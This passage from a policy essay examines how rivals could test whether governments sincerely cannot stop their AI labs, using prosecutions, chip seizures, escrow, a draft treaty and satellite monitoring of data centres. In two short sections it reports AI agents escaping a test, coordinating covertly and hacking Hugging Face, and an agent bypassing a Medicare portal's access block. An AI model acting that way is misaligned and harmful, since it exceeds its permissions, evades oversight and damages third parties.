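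A rival can also compare the people a government prosecutes with those it leaves alone. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, argues that Russia sacrifices criminals who are of little use to it and shields those who help its intelligence services. In October 2024 Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests connected with Cryptex, a money-laundering exchange, about a week after Western governments had seized its infrastructure. Recorded Future thinks so large an operation must have taken some time to prepare, which would mean that the authorities had known about the exchange and waited. It had seen no Russian action against the alleged head of the Conti ransomware group, whom European police had publicly named. Much of this evidence comes from leaked chats between criminals, who have reasons to exaggerate their connections, but the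 comparison is still useful. If a government raids a small AI lab within days of a foreign complaint and leaves its largest lab alone, the raid shows that it can act quickly, and its failure to act against the largest lab suggests that it is only pretending to be unable to.

### Pakistan and Hafiz Saeed

Hafiz Saeed founded Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistani militant group that India and the United States hold responsible for the attacks that killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. Pakistan detained him repeatedly over two decades. The table lists the main detentions.

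| Detained | What had just happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Released in March 2002 |
| August 2006 | Bombs on Mumbai commuter trains the month before | A court freed him in October |
| December 2008 | The Mumbai attacks, then UN sanctions on him | A court freed him in June 2009 |
| January 2017 | Reported American pressure over terrorist financing | A judicial board freed him in November |
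| July 2019 | Pakistan was under international financial monitoring | Convicted in February 2020 |

Saeed's first four detentions are consistent with a government that wanted to appear active until attention moved elsewhere, or with one that wanted him locked up and kept losing in court. Foreign officials disagreed about the fifth at the time. Trump, then in his first term, wrote that Pakistan had found Saeed after a ten-year search, and he credited American pressure. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives replied that Saeed had been living freely, listed his earlier arrests and releases, and advised people to withhold praise until he was convicted.

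This time Saeed was convicted, probably because of pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In June 2018 it had put Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. To get off the list, Pakistan had to complete a 27-point plan that included effective prosecutions, and the FATF reviewed its progress several times a year. Saeed's conviction, for terrorist financing, came days before one of those reviews. Further convictions brought his sentences to a total of 78 years, according to the UN sanctions list, and the FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list in October 2022.

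The committee's patience was sensible, but even Saeed's conviction left questions open. Pakistan never convicted him over Mumbai itself, and Indian media have questioned how strictly it confines him. The violence did not clearly end either. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir. A group claimed the attack at first, and the United States later designated that group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba.

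The case shows how a government that only pretends it cannot act can be pushed into a real prosecution. Staying on the grey list was expensive enough to give Pakistan a reason to convict Saeed whether or not it wanted to. His imprisonment is therefore weak evidence of what Pakistan wanted, but it does show that the state was able to convict him.

### American inquiries into AI labs

American prosecutors and regulators had plenty to investigate in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised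 message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI had been "reckless". He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI replied publicly that it had already investigated at length and published a detailed report, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

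Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) calls the inquiry a mild concession to public opposition. It notes that House members had asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late. A Senate subcommittee cannot fine or charge anyone, but it can compel evidence that others could use, so a subpoena from Hawley would be more serious than his letter. He will lose the chair in January 2027, when the Democrats take the Senate, and a rival can watch whether his successor continues the work.

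The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also planned to question senior executives.

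The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices, but a lab can train a far more capable model without deceiving customers, so even a complete victory for the agency might leave training untouched. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order. Its settlements can be more intrusive. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures. If a government were only pretending that it couldn't stop its labs, a settlement that made a lab destroy a frontier model or submit its next training run to outside checks would take away something the government wanted, while a fine and a promise of clearer marketing would not.

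An open inquiry is only weak evidence that a government is sincere when it says it cannot stop its AI labs. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 sincere governments would open an inquiry, and 60 would go on to bring charges or impose a penalty. Of 100 governments that were pretending, 70 would open an inquiry and 20 would go on to charges or a penalty. A rival that starts out 30% confident that the government is sincere should raise its estimate to 36% when the inquiry opens, and lower it to 20% if the inquiry closes without charges or a penalty.

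The present American government is not asking for that credit, since Trump has said that he opposes slowing AI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, sits on a White House AI task force that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. It also reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. A headline in The News International describes that case as one about young people's safety and mental health, so it too is not directly about training. Because states brought the case, a foreign government should not take it as evidence of what Washington wants.

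### The Medicare portal

Australia faced a different problem, because the lab was in another country. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and reached files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened any patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company noticed the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

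Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later and complained to Altman about the delay. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence, whether to refer the matter to the police and whether the law was adequate. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The outlet's later article, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on emails and texts and describes delays and worries in Canberra too. A government has a reason to avoid a trial if its own emails are embarrassing, whatever it thinks of AI.

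Neither this incident nor the Hugging Face attack seems to have led to a criminal charge, fine or settlement by early December 2026. That is very weak evidence that Australia is indifferent, because it could not have stopped OpenAI's training by convicting the company, and a small breach of an old portal is an unpromising first case. A charge would not have been very convincing evidence of concern either, because a government gives up much less by punishing a foreign company than by punishing one of its own.

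### Innocent reasons for few prosecutions

Prosecutors may have no offence to charge. Australia's criminal code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data when a person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, and the main American hacking statute also requires intent. OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. Hawley's letter made that accusation about the Hugging Face attack, but the METR assessment did not establish when OpenAI found out, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks, which might cover some of these cases. Training a powerful model is seldom an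 offence, so a rival can conclude almost nothing from the lack of prosecutions for it. The rival can reasonably ask whether the government has proposed a statute that would make it an offence.

Courts are also slow. The first REvil verdicts came 33 months after the arrests, and a lab could train several generations of models in that time. A rival that waits for a verdict may decide too late, so it has to judge a case partly by its progress. It can check whether prosecutors have asked a judge to freeze the disputed work until the trial, whether they are meeting their deadlines, and whether the case is moving about as fast as a large fraud case in the same courts.

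In many democracies a leader cannot order a prosecution, and a leader who says so may be telling the truth. The claim is credible only if the leader respects the independence of prosecutors and regulators in other cases. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so he would struggle to claim that he cannot control the agency. A sincere leader who cannot direct prosecutors can still give them more staff and publish what the government knows.

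A government may also be unable to get the evidence it needs, as Russia said of the REvil victims. If a rival's intelligence service has records of a lab's forbidden work, the rival can test this claim by handing over a copy that a court would accept and seeing whether charges follow. Intelligence services rarely like to do this, since the records may expose their sources, but a rival that refuses to share them weakens any complaint it makes about the lack of a prosecution.

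### Losing a case and dropping one

A government that wants to punish a lab may still lose in court. Jurors may find the technical evidence confusing, or a judge may read the statute narrowly. American prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a rival should not treat the lack of an appeal as a sign of unwillingness. Their conduct over the next few months is better evidence. They could sue the company under civil law, which has a lower standard of proof, or charge another defendant if the evidence there is stronger. If the judge found a gap in the statute, the government could ask the legislature to fill it.

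When a government drops a case, the prosecutor ends it even though the court would still hear it. The reason may be honest, such as a witness changing his story. An honest prosecutor can usually say which part of the offence he can no longer prove, and will keep pursuing the rest. The government is more likely to be pretending it cannot stop the lab if the file stays sealed, or if the withdrawal comes just after the lab wins a defence contract or the rival lifts a tariff.

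Even where the law allows an appeal, filing one doesn't prove that a government is trying hard to win. After a court freed Saeed in 2009, Pakistan's government appealed to the Supreme Court with little evidence to offer, and lost the following year. A decade later, while the FATF was checking its progress, the state investigated how his organisations raised and held their money, and it won in court.

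## Seizing or giving up AI chips

Losing its chips stops a lab's training, which can continue during a court case. A government that takes its labs' chips gives up progress that a pretending government would want to keep, so the pretender's extra loss, L, is large. Taking chips is therefore a more promising test than most of the laws and prosecutions governments have tried so far.

The chips are also scarce, because few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A rival can also count chips, but not ideas or engineers' skill. The usual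 unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Two governments would have to agree on the unit before counting chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while the draft treaty defines an H100 by its 16-bit speed and adjusts for precision.

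The same chips serve users and train models, so taking them away also shuts down products that a sincere government may want to keep. A narrower step would be to replace the fast cables between the chips with slow ones. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so the chips could still run models for users but could not easily train a large model together. A sincere government would lose little, while one only pretending that it cannot stop its labs would lose a lot, at least until somebody put the fast cables back.

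### Steps that a government can undo

Governments can give up control of chips to different degrees. The table runs from the easiest step to reverse to the hardest.

| Action | What it takes to undo | What a pretender loses in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips with an outside body | Nothing, because the labs still have them | Secrecy |
| Sealing them while they are switched off | Breaking the seals | All use of them |
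| Moving them to monitored sites at home | Expelling the monitors | Training, if the monitors can recognise it |
| Placing them abroad under another state's control | The host's consent, or force | Whatever the host forbids |
| Destroying them | Buying new ones | All use of them, permanently |

A step that is easy to undo can still set back a government that is only pretending it cannot stop its labs. Sealed chips cannot train AI models, whereas chips in a foreign data center may keep working for the lab over the internet as before. The lab also cannot recover the time its chips spend under seal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, quarterly sales, measured in computing power, would be about six times as large after two years under seal.

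Reversibility matters mainly because it affects how much warning the rival gets. If the rival learns of a broken seal within a day and the forbidden training run takes two months, it still has almost two months to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on this principle, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Destroying the chips gives far more warning. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if a country lost both its chips and the industry that makes them. They still chose monitoring over destruction, because the chips have many uses besides frontier training.

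A change of government threatens the reversible steps more than the others. A new president could break the seals on the first day in office, but could not restore shredded chips and would have to negotiate for chips held abroad. If an election is near, a rival has reason to value shredding chips or sending them abroad more than sealing them.

Even a register of where the chips are would help a rival choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A sincere government might therefore hesitate to hand one over, so reluctance to register chips is weaker evidence of pretence than reluctance to seal them.

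### Chips in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could back its promise of restraint this way. They suggest placing many American chips in a country that Washington has little control over. Americans could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

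The idea responds to the first of Patell and Guest's three objections to escrow, which concerns when the owner gets the assets back. If the date is fixed, a dishonest government can wait for it and break the promise the next day. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because their owner can use them the whole time. Another solution is to return the deposit some years after the country reaches a specified level of AI, which gives its rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

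Their second objection is that nobody knows how much to deposit. A small deposit will not deter an aggressive government, a large one will never win approval at home, and the right amount will rise as AI makes the country richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The third objection is that a government with powerful AI might take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of aggression, so the attacker would have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same time, which is harder but not impossible.

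The scheme needs changing for a government that claims it cannot stop its labs. The host would have to allow only inference on the escrowed chips, because a government that is only pretending loses nothing by escrowing them if its labs can still train on them remotely. Any attempt to train on those chips could trigger the penalty. As with a cash deposit, the penalty should not depend on whether labs train models elsewhere.

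With those changes, escrow could reveal intentions and also make it legally possible to stop a training run, if the host has the power to switch it off and the home government does not. A government that wants to stop its labs should find that attractive. But if it cannot give orders to its labs, it cannot order them to ship their chips abroad either, so it would have to start with chips it owns or make the move a condition of subsidies and state contracts. A willing government might still refuse, for example because it fears that the host would copy the models or keep the chips.

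### A draft agreement on chips

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 details what giving up control of chips might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its technical body's decisions. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would limit further training of models that predate the treaty to 10^23 operations.

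These limits are low enough to forbid labs from repeating work they have already done. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because training methods improve. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 10^24 operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 achieve today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is probably its most controversial part.

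Its chip rules apply to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where private owners could keep title to them. They would submit a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. If monitors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

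Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10^24 limit and when governments could expect to have registered all clusters of each size.

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
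| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. A sincere government could easily miss the 120-day deadline for clusters in university basements. A government that had not declared a cluster of 10,000 chips by then would have no such excuse, so a rival should judge it by whether it declares its large clusters.

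Scher and colleagues admit that no government yet has the political will for such a treaty. But a government does not need a treaty to begin a register or seal a data center, so a rival could also use the draft as a list of requests. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could acquire chips under the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use by paying fair compensation. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, which a rich state could afford if it believed the danger was serious. Officials would still need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without it, even during a war. An American president could therefore reasonably argue that he cannot lawfully confiscate the labs' chips, but the argument would be weaker if a rival found that he had not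 asked Congress for that authority.

### Chips missing from the count

Suppose a country has chips equal to 5 million H100s, an illustrative figure, and its government accounts for 95% of them. The missing 5% amounts to 250,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so together they deliver

250,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second.

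A government could give up 19 of every 20 chips and still train a frontier model of 2025 in about 58 days. This assumes a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a 2025 estimate. The remaining chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than three hours.

| Share of the 5 million chips missing | Missing chips | Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,000 | 58 days |
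| 1% | 50,000 | 289 days |
| 0.4% | 20,000 | About 2 years |

The calculation assumes that somebody has connected the missing chips and is running them as a single system, which would draw as much electricity as a small city. Chips scattered across thousands of offices and laboratories are much less dangerous. Frontier training runs have also been growing, and one ten times as large would take the same chips 580 days.

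Still, public counts are nowhere near accurate enough to rule out a gap of 5%. In April, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the world's total by about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5%, after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). Intelligence agencies may well have better figures, but a rival whose own estimate could be wrong by 5% cannot tell whether a register that matches that estimate is complete.

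A government that announces it has surrendered 95% of its chips calculated that figure from a total it chose itself. The rival can check the total against sales records from Nvidia and the companies that assemble servers, which should show who bought how many. If the records show more chips than the government counted, the rival can look at which ones are missing. A sincere government with poor records will probably have missed many small batches from many owners. A single missing shipment of 50,000 chips, all bought by one company with ties to the defence ministry, is much harder to explain as carelessness.

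### Smuggling and location checks

China's total is especially uncertain because of smuggling. The United States forbids the sale of its most powerful AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents got there anyway by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

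If Beijing promised to register every chip in the country, its list might therefore miss hundreds of thousands even if the promise was sincere. Companies that bought smuggled chips would hesitate to declare them because doing so could expose their suppliers. Beijing could offer an amnesty or buy the chips, as the draft treaty proposes for reluctant owners. A government that did so would be trying noticeably harder than one that only published a deadline.

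Smuggling also shows that a powerful government can want to control chips and fail. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send servers to China, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went to China. The executive has pleaded not guilty. In August Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 advanced servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). A Californian arrested in October is accused of sending $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia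 Chips To China* says those countries did not require licences for such purchases. The Commerce Department has since said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need licences, with an exception for some American-based companies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Washington's failure to track chips through dealers in several countries makes a claim of practical inability more believable, but only for that kind of task. A government that says it cannot stop a frontier lab has to control a few enormous buildings on its own territory.

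The Super Micro case is also a reason not to rely on counting servers. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled labelled boxes with dummy servers to satisfy auditors after the real machines had left for China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* notes that the indictment mentions one audit in August 2025. A state could stage a more convincing display than a few businessmen could, so inspectors have to switch the machines on and measure what they can do.

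Chips that reported their own location would be easier to count, but Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that anyone could rely on such reports yet. The chips then in use had no tracking software. Manufacturers could add it through an update, perhaps bundled with important security fixes, but owners could decline to install it, and a determined state could probably defeat it. Scher and colleagues estimated that developing chips that monitors could trust from a distance would take two to five more years, and building new chips or retrofitting old ones would take further time. Until then, location checks can help catch smugglers but won't do much to expose a government that is lying.

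### How a pretender could fake a surrender

The simplest trick is to give up old chips and quote the number of units. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, and that together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, an older chip. A government that destroyed 800,000 H100s and let its labs keep 800,000 of the TPUs could truthfully say it had destroyed half the chips, but it would have given up less than a third of the computing power.

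The false crackdown described earlier, in which officials seize good chips from a private lab and hand them to a state laboratory, is more worrying. The draft treaty would require notice before the chips moved, but it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, because governments would probably reject the treaty otherwise. A government faking a crackdown could move its best chips to a military base and use this rule to limit inspections. A sincere government that needed to protect military secrets could keep the seized chips somewhere else, and a rival can reasonably ask it to.

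Some countries can quietly replace destroyed chips more easily than others. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while China's Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. If both countries destroyed 100,000 such chips, American production would replace them in about five days, while Huawei would need eight to nineteen months. Destroying them would therefore be far more convincing coming from China, although smuggled and imported chips would shorten the Chinese delay. In general, a country that keeps buying chips can soon replace those it gives up. If its purchases had always grown 2.5-fold a year, it could destroy half the chips it had ever bought and replace them in about five months. The rival should ask for a limit on new chips as well as the surrender of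 existing ones.

A lab that loses its chips at home can rent others abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* roughly estimates that 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent commercially. The 250,000 chips in the earlier calculation would be less than 3% of that supply, though few providers could supply that many in one place. Knowing who owns chips does not reliably show who uses them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how Chinese companies use computing power unless cloud providers have to check who their customers are. A sincere government could forbid its labs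 to rent abroad or, if it lacked that power, give host governments a list of the labs and ask them to block the rentals. Sending the list requires no statute, and a government that was only pretending to be unable to stop its labs would not want the hosts to act on it.

### Chips that the government already owns

Even a government with no power over private labs usually owns some chips, in national laboratories, public universities and ministries. It can seal them or send them abroad without having to win a lawsuit. Its scientists and armed forces would lose chips they use, but a government willing to stop its labs might accept that loss to show that it is doing everything in its power.

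How much a rival learns when a government gives up its own AI chips depends on what a pretender, a government that could stop its labs but says it cannot, plans to do. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 100 and that any government would lose 30 by giving up its chips. A pretender that is secretly building its own frontier model would lose another 120 in progress, so it would refuse. One that relies on private labs might lose only another 5, so it would agree. Giving up the chips is therefore good evidence that the government has no secret project, but poor evidence about whether it can stop private labs. If 80 of 100 sincere governments and 40 of 100 pretenders would give up their chips, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a rival that saw a government do so would raise its confidence in that government's sincerity from 30% to 46%.

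A sincere government may want to keep a few chips, for instance to test the labs' models or forecast the weather. It could accept monitoring of those chips and still give up every cluster large enough for frontier training. A government that refused both the monitoring and the handover would find its position harder to defend.

Governments also acquire chips without seeking them, when customs officers seize a smuggled shipment or a bankrupt company cannot pay its taxes. Officials normally auction such goods, and the highest bidder for AI chips will often be a frontier lab or a company that rents chips to one. A government that wants a halt can withhold the chips from auction, though it will usually lose some revenue. If it sells them to labs it says it cannot stop, it is choosing to supply those labs.

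## Electricity use and heat at data centers

A chip that is training a model turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, whether or not its owner has registered it. A rival that doubts a government's account of its chips can therefore watch the buildings where chips run. Large sites keep their fans, generators and transformers outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that it is hard to hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating.

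### From cooling fans to megawatts

An outsider first has to find the site. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts start with news reports, company announcements and permits, then search free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is 10 metres wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The analysts then use sharper commercial images to help tell an AI data center from a warehouse, looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid.

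The next step is to estimate the site's IT power, the electricity that its computing hardware needs. At a resolution of about 30 centimetres, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products then gives the heat each unit can remove, and

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead exists because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Epoch AI usually estimates a facility's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

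Epoch AI says its estimates of the power used by a data center's computing equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Analysts can also misidentify cooling equipment. In one case, analysts mistook condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious outdoor fans but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

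Public records help narrow estimates of a data center's power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with 200,000 chips. Its cooling equipment implied between 200 and 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The local utility had announced that the site was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW through a new substation. An analyst could have guessed the second figure from an image, because the new substation was about the same size as an existing one.

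### The 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, another Memphis site, as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 MW of IT power. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* bases the estimate on a company filing that listed one group of chips using about 210 MW, a second using 220 MW, and an expansion of more than 400 MW. These add up to roughly 830 MW for the chips and their servers. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% allowance for other computing equipment gives 946 MW.

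Satellite images suggested that the company's figure was plausible, because they showed cooling equipment that could support about 850 MW and gas turbines that could support about 900 MW. Epoch AI's usual margin of error would put the true figure between about 680 and 1,320 MW, although the filing probably narrows that range. A rival studying a secretive state would have no such filing, so it would have to rely much more on the cooling fans.

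Public counts of the chips at Colossus 2 differ more than the power figures do. The groups in the filing add up to at least 440,000 processors, while *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly 770,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken Colossus 2 in power capacity by November, with about 1,037 MW. The gap is well within the margin of error.

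Images are better for testing claims about construction. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware, January 2026) reported that the site had only 350 MW of cooling. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new data center in the United Arab Emirates were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. If a government says it has stopped its labs from building new data centers, a rival can check within months. Checking from above that a finished data center has stopped training is much harder.

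### Signs that a site is running

Epoch AI's figures give the power a site can draw, but the site may use far less. Small clues can show whether a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a study of a 170 MW site in Inner Mongolia, judged buildings to be operating when coloured smears were visible on their fans. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn. The study also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images do not show fan speed, so these clues can hardly distinguish a site at 40% of capacity from one at 90%.

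Heat is a more direct sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at 3.5 metres per pixel. UP42's *SatVu*, a sales page for the images, offers daily coverage anywhere in the world.

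Most of the public evidence that thermal images can reveal activity at a site comes from SatVu, which sells them. SatVu (2025) claimed that an earlier image revealed activity at a bitcoin-mining site in Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the image came from the company's first satellite, whose camera later failed. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that HotSat-2 imaged a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. That is a promising sign that heat can show whether a plant is running, but there seems to be no published figure for the error, in megawatts, when thermal images are used to estimate a data center's power use.

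If a site has its own gas turbines, outsiders can also measure the exhaust. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour, to study the power plant that serves Colossus 2. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so a single reading is too noisy to be useful. They rotated the images to line up the wind directions, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. Then they corrected the result using monitors at seven other power plants, where the satellite method's readings had been too low by a factor of 1.78.

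The plant was first detected in December 2025, when it emitted about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, its emissions averaged about 870 kilograms an hour. Each two-week reading has a random error of around 213 kilograms an hour, so emissions might have to fall by about half before the drop stood out. Even then, the lab might still be running on grid power or cleaner turbines. The permit for the plant's permanent turbines implies emissions of only about 47 kilograms an hour, which this method could not detect.

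| Method | Finest detail | How often | Error or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial photographs | About 30 cm | On request, in clear weather | With other evidence, capacity within a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases |
| Sentinel-2 photographs | 10 m | Every few days | Too coarse to count fans |
| HotSat thermal images | 3.5 m | Daily | No known error figure in megawatts |
| TEMPO exhaust readings | 2 × 4.5 km | Hourly, but averaged over two weeks | About 213 kg an hour in each two-week reading |
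| Permits and utility records | One site or substation | When somebody publishes them | Plans change, and many places publish nothing |

### What a steady load can hide

A lab can stop training without using any less electricity. Suppose it uses 400 MW for training and 600 MW for inference. If the government halts the training, the lab can use the idle chips to serve more customers, and the site will still draw 1,000 MW. A rival that expected electricity use to fall would wrongly conclude that the government had failed or lied. A rival could also mistake a drop caused by repairs or weak demand for a halt in training.

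Outsiders often do not know who is using a site. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use them. Anthropic has had a contract for all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. If either site shut down, a rival would still have to find out whose work had stopped and who had decided to stop it.

More detailed power measurements might distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power readings may allow inspectors to tell AI development from deployment. Such readings require a meter at the site or the utility's help, because one thermal image a day cannot capture changes that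 last seconds.

A lab could disguise the rhythm of training by having its chips run meaningless calculations whenever they would otherwise wait, which would keep the site's power use steady. It could also run these dummy calculations at several sites and move the real training among them, so that a rival never saw one site give off more heat as another gave off less.

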